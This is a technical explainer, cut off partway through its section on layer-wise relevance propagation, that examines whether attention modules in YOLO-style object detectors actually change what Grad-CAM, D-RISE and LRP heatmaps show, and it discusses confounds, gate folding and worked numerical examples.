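# Does adding attention to an object detector change what explanation methods reveal?

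## What does the question ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class and a confidence score. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance systems use them. To make a detector more accurate, engineers often add an attention module, a block that rescales or mixes the network's internal features using weights it computes from the input. They then publish heatmaps to show what the module has done. A heatmap shows how much each region of the image contributed to an output, as an explanation method estimates it. If the new heatmap fits the object more tightly than the old one, people usually conclude that the network now relies on the right part of the image. They may be right, but a heatmap can also change for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.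 The problem is to tell which explanation is correct.

*FireRescue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical study. It added an attention module to YOLOv12n, the smallest version of one detector in the widely used YOLO ("you only look once") family, and trained the model to find fire trucks, firefighters, flames and smoke. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.659 to 0.677 on mAP50. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and adds fewer false boxes. The "50" means that a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The team then ran Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method that combines a layer's activations with the gradient of an output, on difficult scenes where the baseline had missed fire trucks. The baseline's heatmaps showed almost nothing on the missed trucks. The new model's heatmaps concentrated on the trucks, including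 the folding arm of a partly hidden one. Xu and colleagues took this as fundamental confirmation that the module guides the model towards the important targets.

The tighter heatmap cannot be attributed to the added module alone, because the comparison is between the original YOLOv12 and the complete new model, which also has a different upsampler (the component that enlarges coarse feature maps so that the network can merge them with finer ones). When the team tested each change separately, the upsampler alone also brought mAP50 to 0.677. The two models returned different boxes in these scenes too, so where only one of them detected a truck, the comparison is between the heatmap for a detection and the heatmap for a miss.

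It is also not obvious what a better heatmap should look like. Wider and tighter heatmaps have both been counted as improvements, so it is hard to see which heatmap would count as a failure. *SpermYOLO* (2026), which presents a detector for sperm cells and impurities in microscope images, counts its heatmaps as better because they are more compact than the baseline's broad, scattered ones. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) adds an attention module to an image classifier and counts the new heatmap as better because it spreads along the whole crack, while the baseline's covered isolated points. The paper also lists more compact boundaries as a merit, and it presents the heatmaps as a clear explanation of a rise in precision from 0.8007 to 0.8347.

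### How a detector arrives at a box

*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, describes detection as identifying what objects are where. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Single-stage detectors, including the YOLO family, predict locations and classes in one pass.

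A YOLO model processes an image in three parts, in sequence. The backbone is a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its deeper layers, which work on coarser grids, respond to larger patterns. The neck merges the coarse and fine grids, which matters for thin or distant objects that fade as the resolution drops. The head then turns the merged features into box coordinates and class scores for every grid cell. Engineers add attention modules at different points in the model. Xu and colleagues put theirs in the backbone, whereas Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *YOLO-AMC*, tried four positions in the neck of YOLO11, reasoning that evidence of a crack appears at several scales.

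The head of YOLOv4, an older version that takes images of 416 by 416 pixels, outputs 10,647 candidate boxes per image, as Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022) calculated in *YOLO*. It has three grids, of 52 by 52, 26 by 26 and 13 by 13 cells, and each cell predicts three boxes, so the total is (52² + 26² + 13²) × 3. Each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the box's position and size, one for the confidence that it holds an object, and 80 for the classes. Almost all candidates have a confidence near zero. Usually one or two cells, and at most four, respond strongly to a real object, and their boxes nearly coincide.

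The duplicates therefore have to be removed, usually by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Some newer detectors can do without NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a model with two heads on a shared backbone and neck. One head outputs 8,400 candidates and needs NMS. The other learns a single box per object and returns at most 300. They call the NMS-free head the default, but in the current documentation from Ultralytics, the company that develops the model, the default is the head with NMS, because it is slightly more accurate. One trained network can give two somewhat different sets of boxes, so anyone explaining a detection has to choose which set to start from.

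### Channels, latent concepts and post-hoc explanations

A layer outputs a stack of feature maps, each of which is called a channel. In the detector from *Enhancing Small Object Detection with YOLO* (2025), for example, each channel at the end of the backbone is a 20 by 20 grid of numbers, which are high where the channel's pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere.

A latent concept is a pattern that a network learns in training without anyone labelling it. The network encodes the pattern either in a single channel or in a particular mixture of channels, which is a direction in the space of channel activations. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives fur and eyes as examples. It measures how much a concept mattered by the relevance of the corresponding channel, which is the share of the output score that the explanation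 method assigns to that channel. Example images are needed to identify which concept the channel encodes, because the relevance value doesn't show this.

Treating each channel as one concept is a convenience. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) does this for detectors because it gives the finest detail, and notes that the method would also work with directions. How well channels separate concepts has to be measured. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) analysed an image classifier on 200 photographs of animals. It compared the ten channels that carried most of the evidence from the head with the ten that carried most from the body, and typically only three channels were in both groups. About a quarter of the evidence in the ten head channels still came from outside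 the head.

Methods that recover heatmaps or concepts in this way are post-hoc, meaning they relate a trained network's output to its input or internal features while its weights stay fixed. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines concept-based methods in these terms. Comparing a detector before and after adding attention therefore involves two networks and two separate explanations. Any conclusion about what the attention module changed is the analyst's own inference.

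Explaining a detector also means choosing which output to explain. An image classifier gives one score per class, but a detector gives thousands of boxes with several numbers each. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) starts from the score of a detection and passes it backwards through the layers by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose fixed sharing rules keep the total constant from layer to layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) computes separate heatmaps for the class of a detection and for its box coordinates. When Limberg and colleagues averaged heatmaps over 15 images with a person at the same place, the heatmaps for width and horizontal position were wide, those for height and vertical position were tall, and those for confidence and class were closer to the centre of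 the object. Two heatmaps of the same truck from the same network can therefore differ in tightness only because one explains the box and the other the class.

Localisation is how much of a heatmap falls on the object. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap matches what drives the model's output. *AgroVisNet* (2026) warns that a plausible-looking map is no evidence of faithfulness. If a detector recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will lie largely on the water and localise the boat badly.

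### The word "attention"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using the word "attention" for several things. An attention module is part of the network. The most common kind multiplies each channel or position by a weight, called a gate, that is usually between 0 and 1. CBAM, the module in *Enhancing Small Object Detection with YOLO*, weights the channels first and then the positions.

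Self-attention computes each position's new features as a weighted mix of features from other positions, so it moves information across the image rather than only scaling it up or down. Recent YOLO models include it as standard. The backbone in *Attention from Above* (2026) uses the A2C2f block, which contains area attention, a variant that needs less computation. Xu and colleagues modified the same block in YOLOv12, so their baseline already had attention. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) lists another attention block, C2PSA, among the ordinary components of YOLO26s. Tsai and colleagues removed C2PSA from YOLO11 before inserting their own modules, since the two could interact. Their headline comparison is with the stock YOLO11, which still has C2PSA, so their result describes replacing one kind of attention with another.

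Finally, many authors call the heatmap "attention". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies the outputs of Grad-CAM and LRP as attention-based explanations, and *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term "post-hoc attention". Such heatmaps can be produced for networks that have no attention module. The shared name can lead readers to mistake a Grad-CAM heatmap for a picture of what the module does. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, for example, sets out to investigate the module's mechanism, then credits "attention localization", visible in the heatmaps, with fewer false positives. The module's weights may not show what mattered to a prediction either. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued for language models that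 anyone who wants to know which inputs were most relevant to a prediction should use a method built for that purpose, and that there is no compelling reason to use attention weights instead.

### Where a changed explanation can come from

If the heatmap or the list of relevant channels differs after someone adds an attention module, the difference has at least five possible sources, and several can act in the same comparison.

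Training may have produced different features. An attention module changes the signals that reach the rest of the network during training, so even layers far from it can end up with different weights. For example, the old fire-truck detector might have relied on a channel that responds to red paint, while the new one has developed a channel that responds to ladders. Most people who claim that attention improved what a network learned mean this kind of change, which is the only one of the five that requires new latent concepts.

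The gate may act on features that both networks share. For example, each network might have one channel for smoke and one for ladders, both with an activation of 4 on a given image. If the gate computes a weight of 0.1 for smoke and 0.9 for ladders, the next layer receives 0.4 and 3.6. The heatmap shifts from the smoke to the ladder, although the network encodes no new pattern. On a clear day, the two weights might be nearly equal and the shift would disappear.

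The explanation method may handle the new module differently from the layers around it. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a feature of 4, the result is 2, and a method that distributes relevance can assign all 2 units to the feature or pass some to the gate, and from there to every region of the image that helped to set the gate. These choices can produce different heatmaps for the same network. Methods also differ in which changes to a network they reveal. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) trained image classifiers with an extra signal that pushed their activations towards the defect ("attention" here means this training signal, another sense of the word). Raw activation maps then localised the defect better in three of four networks, while Grad-CAM stayed largely unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found, also with classifiers, that some methods give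 almost the same heatmap after a layer's weights are replaced with random ones, so an unchanged heatmap is weak evidence that the network is unchanged.

Adding attention may change which boxes the model detects. If three trucks stand in a row and the old detector finds two of them, a heatmap for the whole image will probably gain a bright patch once the new detector finds the third, because there is one more detection to explain. Even when the box on the screen looks the same, the explanation can start from a different output. Limberg and colleagues showed that when the image shifts by a few pixels, a neighbouring cell takes over the detection of the same object. A small change in scores can likewise lead NMS to keep a different candidate.

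Finally, training runs vary by chance. Each run uses a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Someone who trained the same fire-truck detector twice with different seeds, and no attention module either time, should expect somewhat different heatmaps. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), two independently trained classifiers with the same architecture gave considerably different maps with every method compared. Tsai and colleagues fixed the seed at 0 for all their models. This makes the runs repeatable, but with only one run per model, we can't tell how much the heatmaps would have differed by chance alone. The same seed also may not give two different architectures the same initial weights in the layers they share.

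## What does an attention module do inside a detector?

Most attention modules take a stack of feature maps and return one of the same size, so they fit almost anywhere in a detector without changes to the surrounding layers. Attention modules differ in how they compute their weights and in whether they only rescale features or also carry them from one part of the image to another.

### Gates: squeeze-and-excitation and CBAM

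Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) multiplies each channel by a single number. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers, and many later modules are variations on it. The module first averages each channel over all its positions, which turns a stack of C channels into a list z of C numbers. A small two-layer network then converts this list into gates:

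s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

W₁ reduces the C numbers to C/r, where r is usually 16. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to C numbers. The sigmoid function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies every position in channel c by the gate s_c. The gates don't have to sum to 1, because Hu and colleagues wanted the module to be able to emphasise several channels at once. With 256 channels, the two matrices have 8,192 weights, while an ordinary 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824.

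Each gate depends on the whole image and applies to the whole image. This matters more in a detector than in a classifier. If a photograph shows a fire truck on the left and a pedestrian on the right, both detections get the same gates, so the module can't turn up the ladder channel for the truck and turn it down for the pedestrian.

CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, adds a gate for each position. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, compute the channel gates from the maximum of each channel as well as its average:

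M_c = σ(MLP(average of each channel) + MLP(maximum of each channel))

MLP is the same kind of two-layer network as in SE, and both lists pass through the same weights. The maximum helps with small objects. Suppose a truck covers four cells of a 20 by 20 grid, with an activation of 5 in each and 0 elsewhere. The average over the grid is 0.05, but the maximum is 5.

After applying the channel gates, CBAM takes the average and the maximum across channels at every position, which gives two maps. A convolution with a 7 by 7 filter combines them into one map of gates:

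M_s = σ(conv7×7[average across channels; maximum across channels])

The output is the original stack multiplied by M_c and then by M_s. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Woo and colleagues measured an error of 24.56% for the classifier ResNet50 alone, 23.14% with SE and 22.66% with CBAM. Reversing the order of the two gates raised CBAM's error to 22.78%.

Other gates change the pooling or the small network. Coordinate attention pools along rows and columns separately, so its gates keep some information about position. ECA replaces the two-layer network with a small convolution over neighbouring channels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) explains both in its comparison of lightweight modules.

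A sigmoid gate can only shrink a feature. If the small networks output a neutral 0, each sigmoid gives 0.5, so CBAM's two gates together reduce the feature to a quarter of its original value. *Enhanced Detection of Tiny Objects in Aerial Images* (2025) replaces the sigmoid with 1 + tanh, which ranges from 0 to 2. An output of 0 then leaves the feature unchanged, and the gate can amplify as well as suppress.

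### Self-attention and area attention

Self-attention computes three vectors from the features at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A cell on a truck's wheel might give its own value a weight of 0.7 and the value of a cell on the ladder a weight of 0.3. Its output then contains information about the ladder, which isn't visible at that position. A gate can't do this because it only multiplies the features already at a position, so a feature that is zero stays zero.

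Self-attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every position with every other, so doubling the number of positions quadruples the work. *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) reduces this work with area attention, which cuts the feature map into four equal horizontal or vertical strips and applies self-attention within each strip. On a 40 by 40 grid, full self-attention makes 1,600² = 2,560,000 comparisons, while four strips of 400 positions need 4 × 400² = 640,000. In general, for n positions, h parallel attention heads and d features per head, the computation falls from 2n²hd to ½n²hd.

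The drawback is that a position no longer receives anything directly from the other three strips, although other layers can still carry information across the borders. Tian and colleagues found that using strips instead of full self-attention lowered the accuracy of the smallest YOLOv12 only slightly, from 40.8 to 40.6, and cut the time per image from 1.70 to 1.64 milliseconds. Accuracy here is mAP50–95 on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. This score averages over increasingly strict overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, and is given on a scale of 0 to 100. The block also passes the values through a 7 by 7 convolution and adds the result to the output, which helps to preserve information about where things are.

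### Where engineers insert the modules

Within the backbone, designers often place attention where it needs less computation. *Enhancing Small Object Detection with YOLO* puts CBAM at the very end, where the grid is smallest, and notes that conventional designs often put it in the neck. According to *VajraV1* (2025), which presents a competing detector, YOLOv12 uses its four-strip attention in a late stage of the backbone, also to limit computation. Some designs replace a block rather than add one. *Attention from Above* replaces the standard C2f blocks in a YOLO-World backbone with area-attention blocks. *CAppleNet* (2026), a detector for the stem and calyx ends of apples, replaces YOLO11's C2PSA with coordinate attention, keeping the same number of input and output channels. This swap allows a clean comparison of two types of attention, but it can't show what attention does compared with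 none.

In the neck, a module can act on features before or after the network merges the different scales. *YolovN-CBi* (2025), which detects small drones, tests both. One version applies CBAM before the merge. Another replaces the ordinary convolutional bottlenecks after the merge with CBAM, which also removes some convolutions. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) instead puts CBAM inside the bottleneck of the neck's blocks.

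A module can also sit directly before the head. Woo and colleagues tested this on VOC 2007, an older detection dataset, by adding SE or CBAM before every classifier of StairNet, a multi-scale detector. CBAM raised mAP50 by 0.4 points with both backbones they tried, from 78.9 to 79.3 with the larger and from 70.1 to 70.5 with the smaller. SE raised it to 79.1 with the larger backbone but didn't help with the smaller one, where mAP50 was 70.0.

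An attention module can directly affect only the layers after it. If it sits just before the head, the backbone's activations will differ from those without the module only if training with it has changed the backbone's weights.

### What a gate can and cannot add

If a channel gate has the same value for every image, the next layer can do its work. Suppose that two channels have the values (2, 1) at some position, the gate is (0.9, 0.3), and the next layer's weights are (1, 2). The output is

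(0.9 × 2) × 1 + (0.3 × 1) × 2 = 2.4

Now remove the gate and multiply it into the weights instead, which become (0.9 × 1, 0.3 × 2) = (0.9, 0.6). The output is

2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4

The two networks give the same output for every input, because multiplying a channel by a constant and then by a weight is the same as multiplying it by their product.

This works when the gated features go straight into a convolution. If the network first adds them to features from a skip connection, the next layer can't separate the two, so the gate has to be folded into the preceding layer instead. In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe doing this by multiplying either the preceding convolution's filters and biases or a batch normalisation layer's scale and shift by the gate. An activation function between the convolution and the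 gate can prevent an exact fold. ReLU doesn't, because multiplying its input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, but smoother functions such as SiLU do.

Now suppose the gate varies between images. Another photograph has the same values (2, 1) at this position but different content elsewhere, so the module computes a gate of (0.5, 0.3). The output is then 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 instead of 2.4. No fixed pair of weights can turn (2, 1) into 2.4 in one image and 1.6 in another, but this layer can, because the gate makes its output depend on the rest of the image.

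A gate's average value is therefore a poor measure of what the module adds. To isolate the module's contribution, one can average each gate over many images, multiply the channel's weights by that average, and examine the variation that remains. If the gate on a smoke channel averages 0.4 and stays between 0.38 and 0.42, the network behaves almost the same as one without the module whose smoke channel weights are 60% smaller. If the gate has the same average but varies between 0.1 and 0.7, the module rescales the channel differently for different images, which a plain layer cannot do.

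Even a channel gate that varies across images multiplies every position in a channel by the same number, so it can't move the channel's strongest response from the smoke to the ladder. It can only change the channel's weight relative to the other channels. CBAM's spatial gate can move the strongest response. A spatial gate that is constant across images still can't be folded into a convolution unless it is also uniform across positions, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position.

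A skip connection narrows the range further. Res-CBAM, one of the modules that Tsai and colleagues tested for crack detection, adds CBAM's output to its input, giving F + M_c M_s F = (1 + M_c M_s)F. The effective gate therefore lies between 1 and 2, so the module can change the relative size of two features by at most a factor of two and cannot switch a channel off.

### Why a constant gate can still matter

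Two networks that can compute the same functions may still learn different ones. In the folding example, the effective weight a is the product of a weight w and its gate s. With the gate held fixed, a step of plain gradient descent on w changes a by s² times as much as a direct step on a would. The channel with a gate of 0.9 therefore learns at 81% of the normal speed, and the channel with a gate of 0.3 learns at 9%. Real training is more complicated because the optimiser usually has momentum and the gate itself is learned, but the gate can alter which features develop.

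Huang and colleagues tested this almost directly. They trained image classifiers with attention modules whose input was a learned list of numbers rather than the pooled features of the image. The gates were therefore the same for every image, so the team could merge them into the backbone after training, leaving an ordinary ResNet50 with no extra parameters. It reached 76.70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for a ResNet50 trained in the usual way. The two networks have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the 0.57-point difference. Training with the gates made it easier to find a better solution that the plain network could already represent.

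In YOLOv12, a more drastic case, Tian and colleagues added a shortcut around the blocks, with a scaling factor that does not depend on the image. The largest model failed to converge when the factor was 0.1 but trained successfully when it was 0.01.

An attention module may change a detector's features during training even if its gates hardly vary in the trained model. Those changes would stay in the weights after the gates were folded away, so nearly constant gates don't show that the module did nothing.

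### How much do gates vary in trained networks?

In 2017, Hu and colleagues examined the gates in a ResNet-50 classifier with SE modules. They averaged the gates over fifty images each of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, and compared the averages on fifty channels at several depths. In an early stage, the four classes had very similar gates. At the end of the fourth stage and the start of the fifth, the gates differed clearly between classes and also varied among images of the same class. In the next block, most gates were close to 1, and a gate of 1 leaves its channel unchanged. In the last block, the gates followed a similar pattern for every class, apart from a modest change in scale. Removing the modules from the final stage raised the top-5 error by less than 0.1 points.

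Huang and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion about the same kind of network on the same dataset. They measured how much each channel's gate varied across images and found standard deviations close to zero. Most gates settled near a constant within about thirty passes through the training data.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a gate can vary very little in absolute terms and still have a slightly different average for goldfish than for planes. Hu and colleagues plotted selected blocks to look for differences between classes, while Huang and colleagues were looking for something they could replace with a constant. Neither result measures how much the remaining variation contributes to the output. Replacing each trained gate with its average and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this more directly.

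The evidence for detectors is weaker. Huang and colleagues say that near-constant gates also occur in detection and segmentation, but they show this only for the first attention module in models trained on COCO. One would expect little variation there anyway, and Hu and colleagues also found that early gates hardly depend on the class. Whether deeper modules behave differently remains an open question.

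The pattern from classifiers may not carry over to detectors. In *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation*, Martins, Coimbra and Renna (2025) studied channel gates in U-Net, a network that outlines regions in medical images. The gates did not become more specialised with depth, which they attribute to U-Net's skip connections from early to late layers. The modules also did not seem to filter out uninformative channels, which is the usual explanation of why they work. A YOLO model's neck also merges early and late features, so gates in the model's backbone may behave more like U-Net's than like a classifier's. Claims about what the gates select therefore need measurements from the detector itself.

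### What the accuracy gains show

Attention modules often make detectors more accurate. Hu and colleagues added SE modules to the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and its mAP50–95 on COCO rose from 38.0 to 40.4. Woo and colleagues did the same with CBAM and measured a rise from 27.0 to 28.1 with ResNet-50 and from 29.1 to 30.8 with the deeper ResNet-101. The two teams' ResNet-50 baselines are 11 points apart, so we can't tell from these numbers which module is better.

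Woo and colleagues argue that because the rest of the detector was identical, the gain must come from the better representation that CBAM provides. Attributing the gain to the backbone is reasonable, but "better representation" could mean new features, the same features in better proportions, or an easier training problem. Hu and colleagues also started their detectors from weights trained on ImageNet, so the backbones with and without SE had been trained separately and could already have differed in any layer before detection training began.

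The improvement could also come from extra capacity, since SE adds about 2.5 million parameters to the roughly 25 million of ResNet-50. Hu and colleagues tested this with a version that had the same number of parameters but no pooling, so each position's gates depended only on the features at that position. On ImageNet, the error was 23.30% for the plain classifier, 22.93% for this version and 22.28% for real SE. More than a third of the improvement was therefore possible without the global information that is supposed to make SE work, though the rest does seem to depend on it.

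The 2026 crack-detection study by Tsai and colleagues compared three attention modules in the neck of the smallest YOLO11: GAM (global attention mechanism), Shuffle Attention and Res-CBAM. GAM applies channel gates and then spatial gates, as CBAM does. Shuffle Attention splits the channels into groups, applies a channel gate to one half of each group and a spatial gate to the other, and then shuffles the channels.

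| Model | Parameters | mAP50 | mAP50–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 3,011,043 | 0.9707 | 0.8921 |
| YOLO11n, with C2PSA | 2,590,035 | 0.9833 | 0.9112 |
| Shuffle Attention | 2,340,523 | 0.9893 | 0.9398 |
| Res-CBAM | 3,573,211 | 0.9903 | 0.9430 |
| GAM | 3,021,587 | 0.9917 | 0.9506 |

Tsai and colleagues point out that Shuffle Attention beats the stock model with fewer parameters, so size alone can't explain the gain. It has fewer because it lacks C2PSA, which has about 0.4 million. With C2PSA restored, the Shuffle Attention model had 2,623,019 parameters, 1.3% more than stock YOLO11, and reached 0.9428. This is the closest the study comes to adding a module without changing anything else. The parameter counts are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 123,072 fewer parameters for each of the three attention models at the same accuracy.

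Tsai and colleagues also tested placement by putting each module at each of four positions in the neck, one at a time. All twelve models scored between 0.9389 and 0.9441, at least 0.027 above stock YOLO11. It is unclear why three modules with different designs, acting on grids of different resolution, produced almost the same improvement. Perhaps any gate in the neck is enough, or perhaps the twelve models share some other difference from the stock model. The comparison tables don't include the obvious control, YOLO11 with C2PSA removed and nothing added. The differences between positions are too small to interpret with one training run each.

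These scores don't show whether any features changed, or which ones. Woo and colleagues conjectured from Grad-CAM heatmaps of their classifiers that CBAM helps a network use the features of the target object. Testing such a claim on a detector requires tracing a particular detection back through the network, including through the attention module.

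## How do explanation methods find relevance and concepts for one detection?

To trace a detection back through a network, one first has to choose a starting output. Unlike a classifier, a detector has a fire-truck score for every candidate box, so one has to choose a box as well as a class.

The usual choice is the class score of one box in the final output. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues set this out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, which introduced L-CRP, the detector version of concept relevance propagation (CRP). They treat the output f as a table with one row per box and one column per class, plus four columns for the coordinates. The explanation of class y in box k starts from a copy of this table in which every other entry is zero:

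R(b, c) = f(b, c) if b = k and c = y, and 0 otherwise

If a detector finds two trucks with scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the explanation of the second truck starts with 2.4 in a single entry. These scores are logits, which a sigmoid converts into probabilities.

Heatmaps for the same box can differ depending on which of the detector's scores is explained. In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) examined Tiny YOLOv3, which gives each box a class probability and an "objectness" score for containing any object. They traced a finished box back through duplicate removal to the two neurons that produce these scores and made a heatmap for each. For a correctly detected pedestrian, the class heatmap was strongest on people, including people outside the box, while the objectness heatmap covered every region that might hold an object.

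An explanation can also cover several boxes together. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) offers this option, as well as starting from all positive outputs before duplicate removal. Explaining boxes together can reveal whether a detector uses wheels anywhere in an image, but not whether the wheels mattered for one particular car.

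### Grad-CAM and the loss of position

Grad-CAM needs a score y and a layer. Call the feature map of channel k in that layer A^k. The gradient ∂y/∂A^k_ij measures how much the score would change if the activation in row i and column j rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all Z positions, which gives each channel one weight, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

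heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The ReLU removes negative values, and the software enlarges the result to the size of the image. With a 13 by 13 grid and a 416 by 416 pixel image, each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, so fine outlines in such a heatmap come from the enlargement.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients does no harm in many classifiers. If the network averages each channel over the whole image and then applies one linear layer, the gradient in the last feature map is already the same at every position. But a detector's score for a box depends mainly on features near one place. Suppose a channel that responds to ladders has an activation of 4 on each of two trucks, one at the left and one at the right. The score for the left box has a gradient of 1 at the left truck and 0 at the right one. If these are the only two positions, the average gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM assigns 0.5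 × 4 = 2 to each truck, so the heatmap for the left box highlights both trucks equally.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, proposed FullGrad-CAM to fix this. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k ∂y/∂A^k ⊙ A^k)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In the example, the left truck now gets 1 × 4 = 4 and the right truck gets 0 × 4 = 0.

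Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, using driving scenes, and recorded the eye movements of people who searched the same scenes for vehicles. FullGrad-CAM's heatmaps resembled the human gaze maps more closely than Grad-CAM's did, with both detectors and on both sets of test images. That makes them more plausible to a human reader, but not necessarily more faithful. On COCO, plain Grad-CAM did better in the team's own faithfulness tests, which delete or insert the highlighted pixels. It scored 0.741 for deletion and 0.109 for insertion, against 0.521 and 0.004 for FullGrad-CAM, and higher is better in both tests. Unless the table's labels are wrong, restoring the positions made the heatmaps tidier but not more faithful on that dataset.

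The study also found that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the human gaze maps for two image classifiers. For the detectors, however, the gaze maps usually did better than the gradient methods in the insertion test, even though the people whose gaze was recorded knew nothing about the models. A method that explains classifiers well may therefore explain detectors badly.

A detector's architecture can itself create patterns in these heatmaps. Liu and colleagues saw grid-like patterns with Faster R-CNN and attribute them to a pooling step that divides each proposed region into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Someone comparing two designs could mistake such a pattern for a difference in what the networks learned.

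The colours can also mislead, because Grad-CAM software normally rescales each heatmap so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Kirchknopf and colleagues show a case where Tiny YOLOv3 mistook white text on a red poster for a truck. After this rescaling, the heatmap was bright, as if the detection were certain. When they rescaled all heatmaps in the dataset together, the bright region faded, and they concluded that the detection was uncertain. The confidence score would measure that more directly. Heatmaps from two models, each rescaled separately, can be compared only in shape, because the rescaling removes any difference in strength.

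Rescaling them together is safer if the explanation starts from logits. If it starts from a probability p, every gradient is multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a confident detection can look weaker than a doubtful one.

### Masking the image: RISE and D-RISE

Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, without using gradients or activations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed the best-known version for classifiers, *RISE* (randomized input sampling for explanation).

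Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, describe how RISE makes its masks. It starts with a small grid and sets each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image x by the mask M leaves some regions visible and blacks out others. After many masks, the value of pixel i is

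S_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) · M_i] / E[M_i]

where E is the average over masks and f is the classifier's score. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if the mask values are only 0 and 1, this is simply the average score among the masks that keep pixel i.

For each masked image, a detector returns a new list of boxes rather than a single score, and the truck's box may have moved, changed class or disappeared. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) solves this with D-RISE, which compares the detections in the masked image with the original detection, scoring their similarity in both location and class. This similarity replaces the classifier's score as the weight of the mask.

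Suppose four masks give similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to the original truck detection. Only the first two masks keep the ladder visible, so a pixel on the ladder gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A pixel in the sky is visible under the first and third masks and gets (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The sky scores above the overall average of 0.5 only because it was visible with the ladder once by chance. With enough masks such coincidences average out, but each mask requires another run of the detector. Dreyer and colleagues report that D-RISE takes minutes per image, while their own method takes seconds. Liu and colleagues add that objects of different sizes need masks of different sizes, and that D-RISE's heatmaps often have noisy backgrounds.

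D-RISE is useful for comparing detectors with and without attention because it treats both in the same way. It needs only inputs and outputs, so nobody has to decide how to handle an attention gate, and Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. However, a half-blackened photograph is unlike ordinary training data, and two models might react differently to the blackening itself. D-RISE also produces only a heatmap of the image, which can show that the ladder region mattered but not which channel or concept inside the network responded to it.

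### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the score of the chosen box and shares it out among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. Take a neuron j whose relevance is R_j. Its input i contributed z_ij, the activation of i times the weight between them, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions. The basic rule gives each input its proportional share:

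R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the shares it gets from all of them.

For example, a last layer might compute a truck score of 1.0 from three channels:

- ladder: activation 2 × weight 0.4 = 0.8
- red paint: activation 1 × weight 0.4 = 0.4
- smoke: activation 1 × weight −0.2 = −0.2

The contributions add up to 1.0, so the ladder gets a relevance of 0.8, the paint 0.4 and the smoke −0.2. The negative value means the smoke counted against the detection.

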